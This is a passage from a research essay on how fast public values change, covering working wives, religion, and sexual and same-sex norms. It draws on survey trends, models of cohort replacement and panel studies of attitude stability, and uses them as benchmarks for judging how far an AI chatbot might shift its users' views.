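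The World Values Survey question, whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, also specifies a shortage, so its answers can't extend the Gallup series. Comparing answers across the survey's own rounds also requires care, because the latest complete round offered five possible answers and earlier ones offered three.

### Why slow, then fast, then slow?

Wives' employment followed a similar course to Americans' approval of it. Fernández calculates that about 2 percent of white married women aged 25 to 44, outside farming, were in the labour force in 1880. The share rose by 0.1 percentage points per year until 1920, by 0.5 until 1950 and by 1.3 until 1990, and then stayed roughly level. Economists often find this S-shaped curve when people learn about a new product, such as a better seed. Fernández proposes that women were similarly learning how a job would affect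 their marriages and children.

In the model, a woman takes a job if:

*u*(*h* + *w*) − *u*(*h*) > *l* + *p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

The left side is what her wage, *w*, adds to the household's well-being when her husband earns *h*. On the right, *l* is her dislike of working. *H* and *L* are a high and a low estimate of the long-run harm to her family, and *p* is the probability she assigns to *H*. She bases *p* on private information inherited from her mother and on a rough impression of how many women worked in the previous generation.

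Daughters learn much from that rough impression only when opinion is divided. Suppose almost everyone believes the harm from wives working is high. Perhaps 3 percent of wives would work if that were true, and 4 percent if it were false. Nobody can tell 3 percent from 4 with a rough impression, so daughters learn little and attitudes barely move. Once opinion is more divided, the figures might be 35 and 55 percent, and daughters can learn more by looking around their neighbourhood. Beliefs then change quickly, more women work, and the next generation has even better evidence. When nearly all wives work, the two figures are close again and learning slows.

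Wages affect the speed of change in two ways. Higher pay draws some women into work at once, and the next generation then revises its beliefs by observing them. Fernández set the model's parameters to match figures from 1980 to 2000 and found that it reproduced changes in married women's employment since 1880 fairly well. Most of the increase in employment before 1950 came from the direct effect of wages, but their effect on beliefs was critical between 1970 and 1990.

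A good fit does not show that learning was the cause, and Fernández acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for it. An earlier model by Hazan and Maoz produces the same shape from a social norm that weakens as more women break it. If Fernández is right, a grandmother and granddaughter may both want a stable marriage and happy children and disagree only about whether a job would endanger them. Approval could then rise by 50 points without any change in what people ultimately value.

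The reasons people gave Gallup in 1969 fit both accounts. Some opponents blamed working mothers for juvenile delinquency, a belief that evidence could correct. Others said that a woman's place is in the home, and how many contented working mothers lived nearby may not have mattered to them.

### Different questions, different speeds

Americans' answers to related questions changed at very different speeds in the same years. According to Smith's figures, the share who rejected the idea that a wife should put her husband's career before her own rose from 43 to 81 percent between 1977 and 1998, or 1.8 points per year. Belief that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as one who stays at home rose by 0.9 points per year. Approval of working wives, already at 67 percent in 1972, rose by only about half a point per year. Support for full-time work by mothers of children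 under school age was still low, at 12 percent in 1994.

The measured speed of change also depends on the population. *Understanding Cultural Change* (Fernández, 2025) reports that approval of working wives among white women aged 25 to 44 rose from below 20 percent in 1945 to over 80 percent in the 1970s. That is at least 1.8 points per year, faster than the rise among the whole public between 1945 and 1969.

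Real series are also less smooth than an S-curve. In Gallup's polls, the share of people willing to vote for a woman for president was 33 percent in both 1937 and 1945, then reached 48 percent by 1949 and only 52 percent by 1955. The rise from 1945 to 1949 was nearly 4 points per year, but some of it may be due to a change in wording. In 1937 Gallup had asked about a woman "qualified in every other respect", which implied that her sex was a defect, and by 1949 it had dropped the phrase.

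Attitudes can also reverse, which Fernández's model does not predict once people have learned that the harm is low. The General Social Survey's *fefam* item asks whether it is much better for everyone if the man is the achiever outside the home and the woman looks after home and family. In unweighted counts of those who chose an answer, agreement fell from 66 percent in 1977 to 35 percent in 1994. It was still 36 percent in 2010, then fell to 20 percent by 2021 and rose to 30 percent by 2024. The latest rise, at 3.5 points per year, was more than twice as fast as the fall from 2010 to 2021. Some of it may be an artefact, because the survey added web interviews in 2021 and people may answer differently without an interviewer present.

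However, a second survey also found a reversal. IPS Journal reports that the share of Republican men who wanted women to return to their traditional roles rose from 28 percent in May 2022 to 48 percent in November 2024, while Democrats' views changed little. That is 8 points per year, much faster than any change in the table for the whole public. But some of the rise may be due to changes in which men called themselves Republicans, since people can join or leave a party in two and a half years.

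A historical speed is therefore hard to use without knowing how divided people were at the time. On the simplest S-shaped curve, the logistic, speed is proportional to the share who agree multiplied by the share who do not. That product is 0.25 at an even split and 0.09 at 10 or 90 percent agreement, so the same pressure would move opinion nearly three times as fast at an even split. An AI system tested on a question that splits the public evenly could look much more powerful than whatever moved approval of working wives after 1998, even if both were equally strong.

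## How fast have religious belief and sexual norms moved since surveys began?

American approval of working wives rose an average of 0.8 points per year over nine decades. Opinion on religion and sex has moved two or three times as fast in some countries for a decade or more.

The table lists speeds of change for religion and sexual norms, with the question wording shortened. The figures on the importance of religion come from Gallup's *Drop in U.S. Religiosity Among Largest in World*, which uses the company's World Poll of more than 160 countries. For Greece, Italy and Poland, that report gives only the size of the fall. The attendance figures come from Shimron (2026), in *Gallup Poll*, and those on same-sex marriage, gay and lesbian relations and changing one's gender come from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). The rest come from older Gallup polls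 and the General Social Survey. The speeds are calculated from the pollsters' percentages by division.

| Answer | Country | Years | Start and end, percent | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is an important part of daily life | United States | 2015–2025 | 66 to 49 | −1.7 |
| Same | Greece | 2013–2023 | fall of 28 points | −2.8 |
| Same | Italy | 2012–2022 | fall of 23 points | −2.3 |
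| Same | Poland | 2013–2023 | fall of 22 points | −2.2 |
| Rarely or never attend services | United States | 1992–2025 | 42 to 57 | +0.5 |
| Premarital sex is acceptable | United States | 1969–1985 | 21 to 52 | +1.9 |
| Sex between an unmarried man and woman is morally acceptable | United States | 2001–2018 | 53 to 69 | +0.9 |
| Premarital sex is always or almost always wrong | United States | 1972–2024 | 47 to 20 | −0.5 |
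| Same-sex relations are always wrong | United States | 1974–1987 | 66 to 76 | +0.7 |
| Same | United States | 1987–2012 | 76 to 43 | −1.3 |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | United States | 1996–2022 | 27 to 71 | +1.7 |
| Same | United States | 2022–2026 | 71 to 65 | −1.5 |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | United States | 2001–2022 | 40 to 71 | +1.5 |
| Same | United States | 2022–2026 | 71 to 62 | −2.3 |
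| Changing one's gender is morally acceptable | United States | 2021–2026 | 46 to 38 | −1.6 |

No national figure in the table reaches 3 points per year. The speeds measured over four or five years are much less certain than the others, because sampling error alone could raise or lower them by about a point per year.

### Ten years of religious decline

Few countries have seen a fall as fast as the American one. Since 2007, only 14 of the countries in the World Poll have dropped more than 15 points in any ten-year period, and the few that dropped more than the United States are mostly wealthy. The global median has hardly changed, averaging 81 percent since 2007 and reaching 83 percent in 2024. The median in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, was 36 percent that year, so Americans have been moving towards views that were already common in other rich countries.

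A search for the largest falls also tends to exaggerate them. Suppose a country's first poll is 3 points too high by chance and its last is 3 points too low. Its measured fall is then 6 points too large, which makes it more likely to be on the list. The fastest true decline in religion may therefore be somewhat slower than Greece's 2.8 points per year.

The American decline may also have paused. In the World Poll, Americans were as evenly divided in 2025 as in 2024. Shimron reports that in a separate Gallup series on how important religion is to people, the share answering "very important" has stayed within about a point of 47 percent since 2021. If the pause is real, the fall before it was faster than the ten-year average.

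### Three stages over 250 years

Religious decline takes much longer than a decade of polling can cover. Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues (2025) argue in *The three stages of religious decline around the world* that countries lose religion in a fixed order. People first stop attending services, because attendance takes the most time and effort. Later, religion becomes less important to them, and finally they stop calling themselves Christians, Buddhists or members of another faith.

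To test this, Stolz and colleagues compared adults under 40 with older ones in 111 countries. In Senegal, which is still very religious, the young attended services less often than their elders but valued religion about as much. In Denmark, one of the least religious countries, the main difference was that fewer young people claimed a religion. Countries in between tended to have gaps between young and old in attendance, in how much they valued religion, and in whether they claimed one.

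They then estimated how long the process takes, using 17 countries that the World Values Survey and its European sister had covered at least five times. They assumed that the share of religious people follows an S-shaped curve:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*a* × (*t* − *b*)))

Here *t* is a country's position on a timeline common to all countries, *b* is the point at which half the population is still religious on that measure, and *a* sets how steep the decline is. Each country contributes at most 40 years of data. Stolz and colleagues placed more religious countries earlier on the timeline and less religious ones later, then chose the time scale that best fitted these short segments to the curves. They estimated that the full transition takes close to 250 years.

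That is hard to reconcile with the speeds in the table. Suppose the importance of religion takes half of those 250 years to drop from 95 percent to 5 percent. It would then fall by an average of 0.7 points per year, with a top speed of about 1.2 at the curve's midpoint. It has recently fallen by 1.7 points per year in the United States and 2.8 in Greece. Either decline comes in bursts or it takes much less time in some countries than in others. Stolz and colleagues assume the same average pace everywhere and say this assumption may be wrong.

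Religion has also grown in some places. South Africans became more religious on all three measures during the survey years. In Russia, Serbia, Georgia and other formerly communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities, young people are about as religious as old people, and in some of these countries more so. Stolz and colleagues attribute this to a nationalist and religious revival after communist repression ended, and expect it to pass, as an earlier revival did in South Korea. But forty years of data is too little to tell whether a revival is a pause in a 250-year decline or the start of something else.

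The study's explanation for the decline is that medicine, welfare states and other secular institutions now meet needs that religion used to meet. On this account, parents may still teach the faith but no longer make visible sacrifices for it, so their children find it less convincing. The study does not test this explanation. Sceptics think each country secularizes, or doesn't, for its own reasons, and the exceptions give this view some support.

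### Premarital sex, adultery and same-sex relations

Gallup first asked Americans about premarital sex in 1969, when 68 percent of adults called it wrong, according to Lyons in *Teen Attitudes Contradict Sex-Crazed Stereotype*. Evidence from earlier in the century is mostly indirect, such as the small share of births outside marriage.

Much of the early change came within a few years. Gallup reports that disapproval had dropped to 47 percent by the early 1970s. If that poll took place in 1973, disapproval fell by about 5 points per year, faster than anything in the table. NORC, the research organisation that runs the General Social Survey, fitted a straight line to all of Gallup's readings from 1969 to 1985 and found that approval rose by 1.6 points per year. Dividing the total rise by the number of years gives 1.9 because that method uses only the first and last readings. NORC found no trend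 from 1985 to 1990.

Small differences in question wording affect how much opinion appears to have changed. In 2001, 60 percent of Americans told Gallup that it was not wrong for a man and a woman to have sex before marriage, but only 53 percent called sex between an unmarried man and woman morally acceptable. Gallup (2018) reports that the second figure had reached 69 percent by 2018. In 1985, 52 percent had found premarital sex acceptable. Approval therefore rose by 8 points between 1985 and 2001 on the wording closer to the 1985 question, whereas comparing the 1985 figure with the 53 percent would suggest almost no change.

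The General Social Survey's long series avoids this problem. Downey's *Sexual morality* uses it to show that the share of respondents calling premarital sex always or almost always wrong fell from about 47 percent in 1972 to about 20 percent in 2024. Opinion moved by an average of 0.5 points per year, a tenth of its possible speed around 1970, though both figures describe the same change in the same country.

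Americans did not become more accepting of other sexual behaviour. An average of 70.5 percent said that extramarital sex was always wrong between 1973 and 1980, and 83.3 percent said so in 2008, according to a later NORC report. Downey says opposition to extramarital sex barely changed. Both could be right if some people moved from "almost always wrong" to "always wrong", because NORC counts only the stricter answer. The share of Americans who said that sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16 was always wrong was the same in 2012 as in 1986, at about two-thirds. Among teenagers themselves, the share who called premarital sex morally wrong rose from 30 percent in 1977 to 42 percent in a later survey that Lyons cites.

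Support for legal same-sex marriage grew by 1.7 points per year for 26 years, as fast as the recent fall in the importance of religion and for more than twice as long. People must have changed their minds, since Gallup found that acceptance of gay and lesbian relations rose 25 points among older Americans alone. But disapproval of same-sex relations had risen between 1974 and 1987, and someone who measured American opinion over only those 13 years would have predicted the opposite of what followed.

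### Prejudices that hardly moved

Attitudes to gay people changed at a different speed from attitudes to some other groups. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) analysed 9.5 million tests that Americans took on the public website Project Implicit between 2007 and 2024. Visitors rated their preference between two groups, such as gay and straight people, from −3 to 3, where 0 means no preference and a positive score means favouring the group with higher social standing. They also took the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort words and pictures when, say, thin people share a key with good words and when fat people do.

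The stated preference for straight over gay people fell from 0.61 to 0.08. The preference for young over old people fell only from 0.53 to 0.36, and the preference for thin over fat people only from 0.96 to 0.65. On the implicit test, bias about sexuality fell 61 percent, bias about age did not change, and bias about weight rose 13 percent. The rise is less certain because the test's pictures changed in 2010.

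These averages do not show how many people changed their answers, so they cannot be converted into points per year. Stated bias over sexuality fell by about 0.5 percent of the scale's length per year. The visitors were volunteers, two-thirds of them women, with an average age of 30. Charlesworth and colleagues weighted the answers to keep the mix of visitors constant, but that mix can still differ from the American public. University of Illinois' *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (2025) describes research that found falling bias in other countries too.

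### Security, delay and a tipping point

Norms about homosexuality changed much faster than most others. In *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, the political scientist Inglehart (2018) offers an explanation that covers both long periods of stability and sudden change. Societies where many children die and poverty is common favour what he calls pro-fertility norms, which give women the role of bearing and raising children and condemn sex that does not lead to births. When survival becomes secure, people can adopt individual-choice norms, which leave such matters to each person.

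The explanation has three steps:

1. People form their basic values when young, so only those who grow up in security readily accept the new norms.
2. National opinion follows 40 to 50 years later, because the secure generations need that long to replace the older ones.
3. Once the new norms seem to have majority support, the wish to conform begins to favour them, and even people who grew up with the old norms change their views.

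Simple arithmetic gives the length of the delay. Suppose a country becomes secure in 1950, and half its adults are always over 45. People born after 1950 will then make up half of the adult population in 1995. Until then, most adults will have been born in the insecure years, so a survey would show slow change. The third step would explain how approval of same-sex marriage could rise by 44 points in 25 years, which is too fast for births and deaths alone to account for.

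Inglehart measures individual-choice norms with six survey items, three on acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality and three on gender equality. He finds that these norms are more widespread in rich countries than in poor ones, and that they are gaining acceptance in rich countries as younger generations replace older ones. The theory predicts both patterns, but they don't show how fast the norms changed.

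*Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel, 2015) measures sexual norms using only survey items on the acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, scored from 0 to 1. National averages ranged from 0.03 in Bangladesh to 0.80 in Sweden. Over an average of 17 years, acceptance rose by more than 0.05 in 37 of 50 societies and fell by more than 0.05 in five. In 11 rich societies it rose by 0.20 between 1981 and 2008. This average rise could mean that a fifth of the population went from complete rejection to complete acceptance, at 0.7 percentage points per year, or that everyone moved a fifth of the way. Support for gender equality rose by only 0.10 in those societies, so an index that combines the two subjects mixes a fast change with a slower one.

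### Other explanations

Alexander and colleagues put more weight on opportunity than on security, arguing that people value a freedom when they can use it. Someone who expects a long life, has an education and need not raise many children has more use for the freedom to divorce or to live with a partner of the same sex. But wider opportunities lead to acceptance of sexual freedoms only where religion also weakens, because religion protects the older norms. They found that people's views depended more on opportunities shared across their society than on their own advantages over others. This fits a theory of social norms better than one in which individuals respond only to their own comfort.

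All these accounts rely heavily on comparisons between rich and poor countries, which also differ in religion, law and schooling. The delay of 40 to 50 years is particularly hard to confirm because most countries that were rich in 1960 were still rich in 2010. Past and present security therefore predict nearly the same ranking of countries, which makes a 50-year delay difficult to distinguish from a 20-year one.

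The choice of survey items also matters. Americans became stricter about adultery, although the theory that security makes people tolerant of sex unrelated to raising a family predicts the opposite. A defender of the theory could plausibly reply that adultery breaks a promise to someone else, whereas homosexuality is a private matter. But then security alone does not determine which norms change.

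A sudden acceleration also does not prove that pressure to conform has begun to favor the new view. In Fernández's learning model for working wives, change speeds up when opinion is divided, even though no one wishes to conform. To distinguish conformity from learning, a researcher would need evidence that people switched because they had noticed a new majority, which the national trend cannot provide.

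### Reversals since 2020

Americans have recently become less accepting of same-sex relationships, although the idea of a tipping point suggests that a norm with large majority support should be safe from reversal. The share who consider gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 to 64 percent between 2022 and 2023, held near that level, and stood at 62 percent in May 2026. Support for same-sex marriage has fallen more gradually.

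Most of the change came from Republicans. Gallup found that their support for legal same-sex marriage fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent in 2026, or 4.5 points per year. Independents' support fell by six points, while Democrats' stayed at 87 percent. Some of the Republican fall may come from people joining or leaving the party. But if Republicans did change their minds, people may conform more to their party than to the nation. Gallup notes that supporters had been a narrow majority of Republicans for only two years. A Republican who wanted to fit in with other Republicans therefore had little reason to stay with the national majority.

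The Project Implicit data also show a reversal, which began around mid-2020 on most of the implicit tests. Between 2021 and 2024, average bias rose on all seven topics that Charlesworth and colleagues studied. They suggest that political rhetoric and a series of upheavals in those years made hostility seem more normal. Unlike Inglehart, who traces attitudes mainly to how people grew up, they think attitudes depend on the current social environment, which can change quickly.

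A critic in the opinion magazine UnHerd (2026) objected that researchers had oversold a rise of about 10 percent in anti-gay bias. The objection has some merit for the whole sample, because stated bias over sexuality was so small by 2021 that a 10 percent rise was only about 0.01 on a scale six units long. Among conservatives, however, stated bias rose from 0.82 to 1.11, an increase more than half as large as the entire fall for all visitors since 2007. Among younger visitors, the average moved from −0.17 to −0.01, from a slight preference for gay people to almost no preference.

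Other surveys show less sign of a backlash among young men. The Survey Center on American Life (2026) finds that men of Generation Z, born from the late 1990s on, are no more conservative on gay rights than Millennials and much more liberal than men of earlier generations. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *No, young men are not turning away from gender equality* uses the General Social Survey to show that a shrinking share of people, young men included, think men are better suited to politics. But in the same survey, support for the view that the man should be the achiever and the woman should stay at home rose between 2021 and 2024, so whether a backlash appears depends partly on the question.

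### When a law provokes a backlash

A backlash can also stay hidden while national opinion continues to liberalize. Wheaton (2022), in *Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash*, studied the Equal Rights Amendments, clauses on equality between men and women that many American states added to their constitutions from the 1970s on. Their practical effects were unclear, and even supporters valued them largely as symbols, so Wheaton uses them to test how a public declaration affects opinion.

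In the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale between an equal role for women and the view that a woman's place is in the home. Wheaton compared how answers changed over the same years in states that passed an amendment and states that did not. Suppose men's support for an equal role started at 56 percent in both groups, then rose to 66 percent in states without an amendment and fell to 51 percent in states with one. The estimated effect of the amendment would be 51 minus 66, or −15 points.

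The actual estimate was also a drop of about 15 points among men, from about 56 percent, while women's views hardly changed. Support for equality was rising across the country, and UCLA Anderson Review's *Do Social Laws Always Cause a Backlash?* quotes Wheaton's estimate that the amendments set it back by about a decade. If 15 points equals a decade of progress, support was otherwise rising by about 1.5 points per year. A national poll would have shown only slower progress, even though the amendments had caused a large shift against equality among some men.

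States chose whether to pass an amendment, so this was not an experiment. But states that passed one were, if anything, becoming more liberal beforehand, which would make a backlash harder to find. The effect also appeared when Wheaton compared only counties on either side of a state border, and it had not faded after 40 years.

Wheaton attributes the backlash to people's concern for the values of their children and neighbours. A father with traditional views who expects a new law to make his children more liberal will argue for tradition more forcefully to counteract the law's influence. Consistent with this, the backlash was stronger among men with children. There was also a backlash in the other political direction, with support for gay rights rising in states that had banned same-sex marriage.

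Wheaton finds that the Supreme Court's 2015 decision to legalize same-sex marriage caused a backlash in states that had not chosen to allow it. National support still continued to rise until 2022. Charlesworth and colleagues cite other studies in which legalization quickly changed the course of attitudes, which they interpret as people adjusting to a new norm. A law may persuade people who are undecided while hardening the opposition of those who feel that it threatens their way of life.

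Wheaton found no such backlash against women's entry into paid work or their election to political office, two changes that laws did not bring about.

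## Do people change their minds, or do new generations replace them?

National rates of value change combine people changing their minds with cohort replacement, in which people die and young people reach adulthood. A law or a chatbot can change the minds only of living people. Religion has lost importance for Americans at 1.7 points per year, but if most of that fall came from replacement, living Americans changed much more slowly. An AI system that moved its adult users by 1.7 points per year would then be changing their values unusually fast, even though it only matched the national trend.

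AI's influence on children shows up in polls as generational replacement. Most pollsters interview only adults, so a girl whose views a chatbot shaped at 12 enters the polls at 18 as part of a new generation. The yardstick for AI's influence on adults is how fast the average view changes among people born in the same years (within-cohort change).

### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose that in 2000 half of a country's adults were born before 1950, and that 80 percent of them call religion important, compared with 40 percent of younger adults. The national figure is 60 percent. By 2020 the older group has shrunk to a fifth of all adults. If both groups still answered as before, the national figure would be 48 percent. Suppose a poll instead finds 43 percent, because the share calling religion important has also dropped by 5 points within each group. Of the 17-point fall, 12 points came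 from replacement and 5 from within-cohort change.

With any number of cohorts, the split is:

total change = sum of (change in each cohort's share of adults × its average percentage) + sum of (each cohort's average share of adults × change in its percentage)

The averages are those of the first and last polls. The first sum is replacement and the second is within-cohort change.

A shorter formula gives the speed of replacement:

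points per year from replacement = share of adults replaced each year × (percentage among those entering − percentage among those leaving)

If adult life lasts 50 years, about 2 percent of adults are new each year. With a gap of 40 points between new adults and those who die, replacement moves national opinion by 0.8 points per year. Adult life in rich countries is closer to 60 years, so 2 percent is slightly high, and the speed there would be about 0.7 points per year.

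The table reverses the formula, dividing speeds from the polls by 2 percent to find how large the gap would have to be for replacement alone to produce them.

| Answer | Country and years | Points per year | Gap needed, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of working wives | United States, 1972–1998 | +0.5 | 25 |
| Rarely or never attend services | United States, 1992–2025 | +0.5 | 25 |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | United States, 1996–2022 | +1.7 | 85 |
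| Religion is important in daily life | United States, 2015–2025 | −1.7 | 85 |
| Gay or lesbian relations are acceptable | United States, 2022–2026 | −2.3 | 115 |
| Religion is important in daily life | Greece, 2013–2023 | −2.8 | 140 |

No gap can exceed 100 points, so replacement cannot move a population by more than about 2 points per year. Unless migration or polling error explains it, part of any faster change must come from living people changing their answers. But replacement can easily account for changes as slow as the first two.

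### Can replacement explain the fall in religion?

A gap of 85 points would mean, for example, that 90 percent of Americans who died thought religion was important and only 5 percent of new adults did. With about 1,000 people in each poll, sampling error means the true fall could have been as slow as 1.3 points per year. But for generational replacement alone to explain even that fall, the gap would have to be 65 points, which is still implausibly large.

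Generations do not differ nearly that much. Zeale's *Gallup religious affiliation in US remained stable for past 5 years* reports that about 56 percent of Millennials and members of Generation Z identify as Christian, compared with more than 70 percent of older generations. These groups are broad, and the figures measure Christian identity rather than the importance of religion, so the gap between the very old and the very young on importance may be much wider. But even a gap of 40 points would explain less than half of the fall.

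Living Americans must therefore have become less religious too. Gallup also found that the share of people with no religion had grown within each generation. Downey (2026), in *Have the Nones hit a ceiling?*, held the mix of cohorts constant to remove the effect of replacement, and found that the share without a religion still generally rose from 1990 to 2020.

This seems to contradict Inglehart, whose 2018 work attributed religious decline almost entirely to replacement. Different time spans explain some of the disagreement. Over several decades, American religion declined slowly enough for a moderate gap between generations to account for most of the change, and Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, attributes the long decline largely to generational shifts. Over the ten years from 2015, religion declined too fast for such a gap to account for most of the change.

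Inglehart later revised the claim. In *Secularization Accelerates in High-Income Countries*, a chapter of his 2021 book, he extended his tipping-point theory to religion, arguing that pressure to conform now sped up the decline. He reported that people in 33 of 49 countries became more religious between 1981 and 2007, but that the dominant trend then reversed. In *Why is religion suddenly declining?*, he wrote that things had changed "with surprising speed". Generational replacement alone is unlikely to explain such a reversal, because the young adults entering the population would have to go from more religious than the people dying to less religious within a few years.

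Replacement alone also doesn't explain the recent pause in the American decline in religiousness. Pew Research Center finds no clear trend since 2020 and little recent change within each birth cohort. If new adults were still much less religious than the people dying, the national average would have kept falling. Downey attributes the pause partly to people born after 2000, who are more likely to have a religion than the earlier trend would predict, and partly to something that has affected every cohort since about 2020.

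### Inglehart's two decompositions

Inglehart also split two other changes in values into replacement and within-cohort change, with very different results. The first was the shift from materialist to postmaterialist values in Western Europe. Materialists prioritize economic and physical security, such as stable prices and public order, while postmaterialists prioritize free speech and having a say in decisions. Inglehart's index, the percentage of postmaterialists minus the percentage of materialists, rose by 30 points over 38 years. Change within cohorts accounted for only about 5 of those points.

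The second was the spread of individual-choice norms, such as acceptance of divorce. Between 1981 and 2009, generational replacement raised Inglehart's index of these norms by 0.265, and change within birth cohorts raised it by 0.435. Change within cohorts thus accounted for about 62 percent of the rise, compared with 17 percent for postmaterialist values.

There is therefore no fixed ratio between how fast a country's values change and how fast living people change theirs. Using the whole rise in postmaterialist values as a yardstick for AI would overstate by a factor of six how fast living people changed. For individual-choice norms, the factor would be 1.6.

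Change within a cohort can reflect aging as well as persuasion. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes German data in which work values became less important to people over their lives. A cohort nearing retirement could show that decline even if nothing in society had changed. Deaths can also change a cohort's average. If churchgoers live longer than others, a cohort will look more religious at 80 than it did at 60, even if none of its members became more religious.

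### Do changed answers last?

A cohort's average, like a national one, hides changes in people's views that go in opposite directions. Panel surveys can reveal these changes because they interview the same people several times. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used such surveys to compare two accounts of how adults answer the same question when asked it repeatedly.

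In the active updating account, people start from their previous answer and adjust it:

answer now = previous answer + new considerations

A woman who befriends a working mother may come to think better of working mothers, and she carries the better opinion into the next interview. In the settled dispositions account, she has a baseline that she acquired earlier in life:

answer now = baseline + passing considerations

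The friendship may still affect her answer this year, but she later drifts back to her baseline.

Three interviews are enough to test the accounts against each other. If changes last, the second answer is the best guide to the third, and the first adds nothing. If people hover around a baseline, the first and second answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted this equation to each survey item:

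expected third answer = *α* + *φ* × *β* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × *β* × first answer

Here *φ* is the weight on the second answer relative to the first. It is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and rises towards 1 as more of the change lasts. The coefficient *β* measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and is 0 if people answer at random. The constant *α* is the same for everyone.

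Kiley and Vaisey used data from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults between 2006 and 2014, each group three times over four years. They tested 183 items on attitudes and behaviour and found no evidence of updating for about 40 percent of them. Most values of *φ* were between 0.5 and 0.6.

One item asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If dispositions were settled, about half of them, or 129, should have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The excess of 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, is the only evidence of lasting change, although this item's *φ* of 0.62 was higher than that of three-quarters of the others.

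On most items, less than 1 percent of people made a lasting change in two years. Even if all of them had moved in the same direction, opinion would have shifted by less than half a percentage point per year. No item showed lasting change in more than 5 percent of people, which would be at most 2.5 points per year. One of the highest figures, for confidence in the executive branch, is weak evidence of changing values because the president changed during the study.

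Gay rights were the main exception. All six items on the subject showed updating, at a time when leading politicians of both parties were endorsing same-sex marriage. Opinion on legalizing marijuana also shifted considerably in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating and attributed the change mainly to replacement.

The test cannot establish that attribution because it does not detect a shift shared by everyone. If everyone moves one step towards "agree" between interviews, the constant *α* absorbs the shift and *φ* stays the same. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this limitation. It matters for a comparison with AI because a chatbot that nudged all its users in the same direction could produce such a shift. Errors in recording answers or understanding questions also push *φ* towards 0.5, so the method tends to understate how much change lasts.

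In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley compared models by how well they fitted all three answers instead of only the third. They treated each item in each of the three groups separately, which gave them 536 three-wave data sets. A settled-dispositions model fitted best in 71 percent of the data sets, an updating model fitted best in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. These are shares of data sets, and neither of their methods can show how many respondents changed their minds.

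Only three items favoured updating in every group: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. All three are behaviours, and a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. Religious activities such as churchgoing also showed updating unusually often, in half of the data sets on that topic. A person who joins a church makes friends there, which gives them a reason to keep going. This may help explain why so much of the recent decline in American religion came from people changing during their lives, although the study ended before most of the fall that Gallup measured.

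### What short panels miss

Sampling error can easily hide the small drift that a slow change produces over four years. Shorter gaps between interviews make the problem worse. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture*, repeated the test with about 400 Germans, with only two to three months between interviews. They found even less updating than in the American data, and noted that the short gap made change less likely.

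Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running panels from five countries to look for slower changes. The panels followed people for between 3 and 36 years and covered 428 measures of attitudes, values and behaviour. Instead of assuming that each answer builds on the last, Lersch's model gives every person a starting level and a straight-line trend of their own:

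answer = personal starting level + personal yearly change × years + passing fluctuation

This model can detect that a man is becoming slightly less religious every year, even if his answers vary too much for any two interviews to show it. It fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures, while a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112. Lersch concluded that people do change in lasting ways throughout their lives.

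However, the changes in Lersch's study were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations per decade according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If answers follow a bell curve and everyone moves 0.07 standard deviations in the same direction, about 3 percent of people cross the midpoint in ten years, or roughly 0.3 percentage points per year. That is less than half of what replacement produces with a 40-point gap. The conversion is rough, but it shows that Lersch's results are closer to Kiley and Vaisey's than the two studies' conclusions suggest.

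Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, argue that the dispute arose because each side asked whether people change at all. A large enough panel will nearly always find some change. They instead measured how much of the lasting variation in people's answers came from change during the panel:

*ω* = variation from change ÷ (variation from change + variation from stable differences between people)

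Passing fluctuations count towards neither. Across 609 items from seven panels, the median *ω* was 0.094 and the highest was 0.26. Views on gender roles and civil liberties had a very low *ω*. Unlike *φ*, this measure counts a steady drift that everyone shares, so the omission of such drift from *φ* cannot fully explain why adults appear so stable. But *ω* treats a change that later reverses as fluctuation. An American who came to accept same-sex marriage in 2012 and rejected it again in 2023 would add little to *ω*, despite having held the new view for more than a decade.

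When Edelmann and colleagues dropped each person's last interview, *ω* usually fell, which supports Lersch's point that longer observation reveals more change. However, *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, an August 2026 conference paper, reports that for several questions in a long British panel, allowing for systematic change did little to improve predictions of people's other answers.

The cause of the slow changes is also unclear. Lersch attributes them to people entering new roles, such as parent or manager, and adapting to them. In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Keskintürk (2024) tested this idea with four panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The study compared changes in political views between people who went through one of six events and people who did not: marriage, first parenthood, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment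 and retirement. None of these events had a substantive effect on the 40 measures of political beliefs and preferences.

If losing a job or having a child barely changes an adult's politics, a chatbot that had a lasting effect on them would be a stronger influence than most events in adult life. But the effects of experience may accumulate. *Class experiences and the long-term evolution of economic values* (2024) explores the possibility that years spent in a social class shape people's attitudes even though a single move between classes has little effect. Comparing people's views before and after one event would largely miss this gradual influence, and so would a short study of a chatbot that people use every day for years.

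### Whose values change

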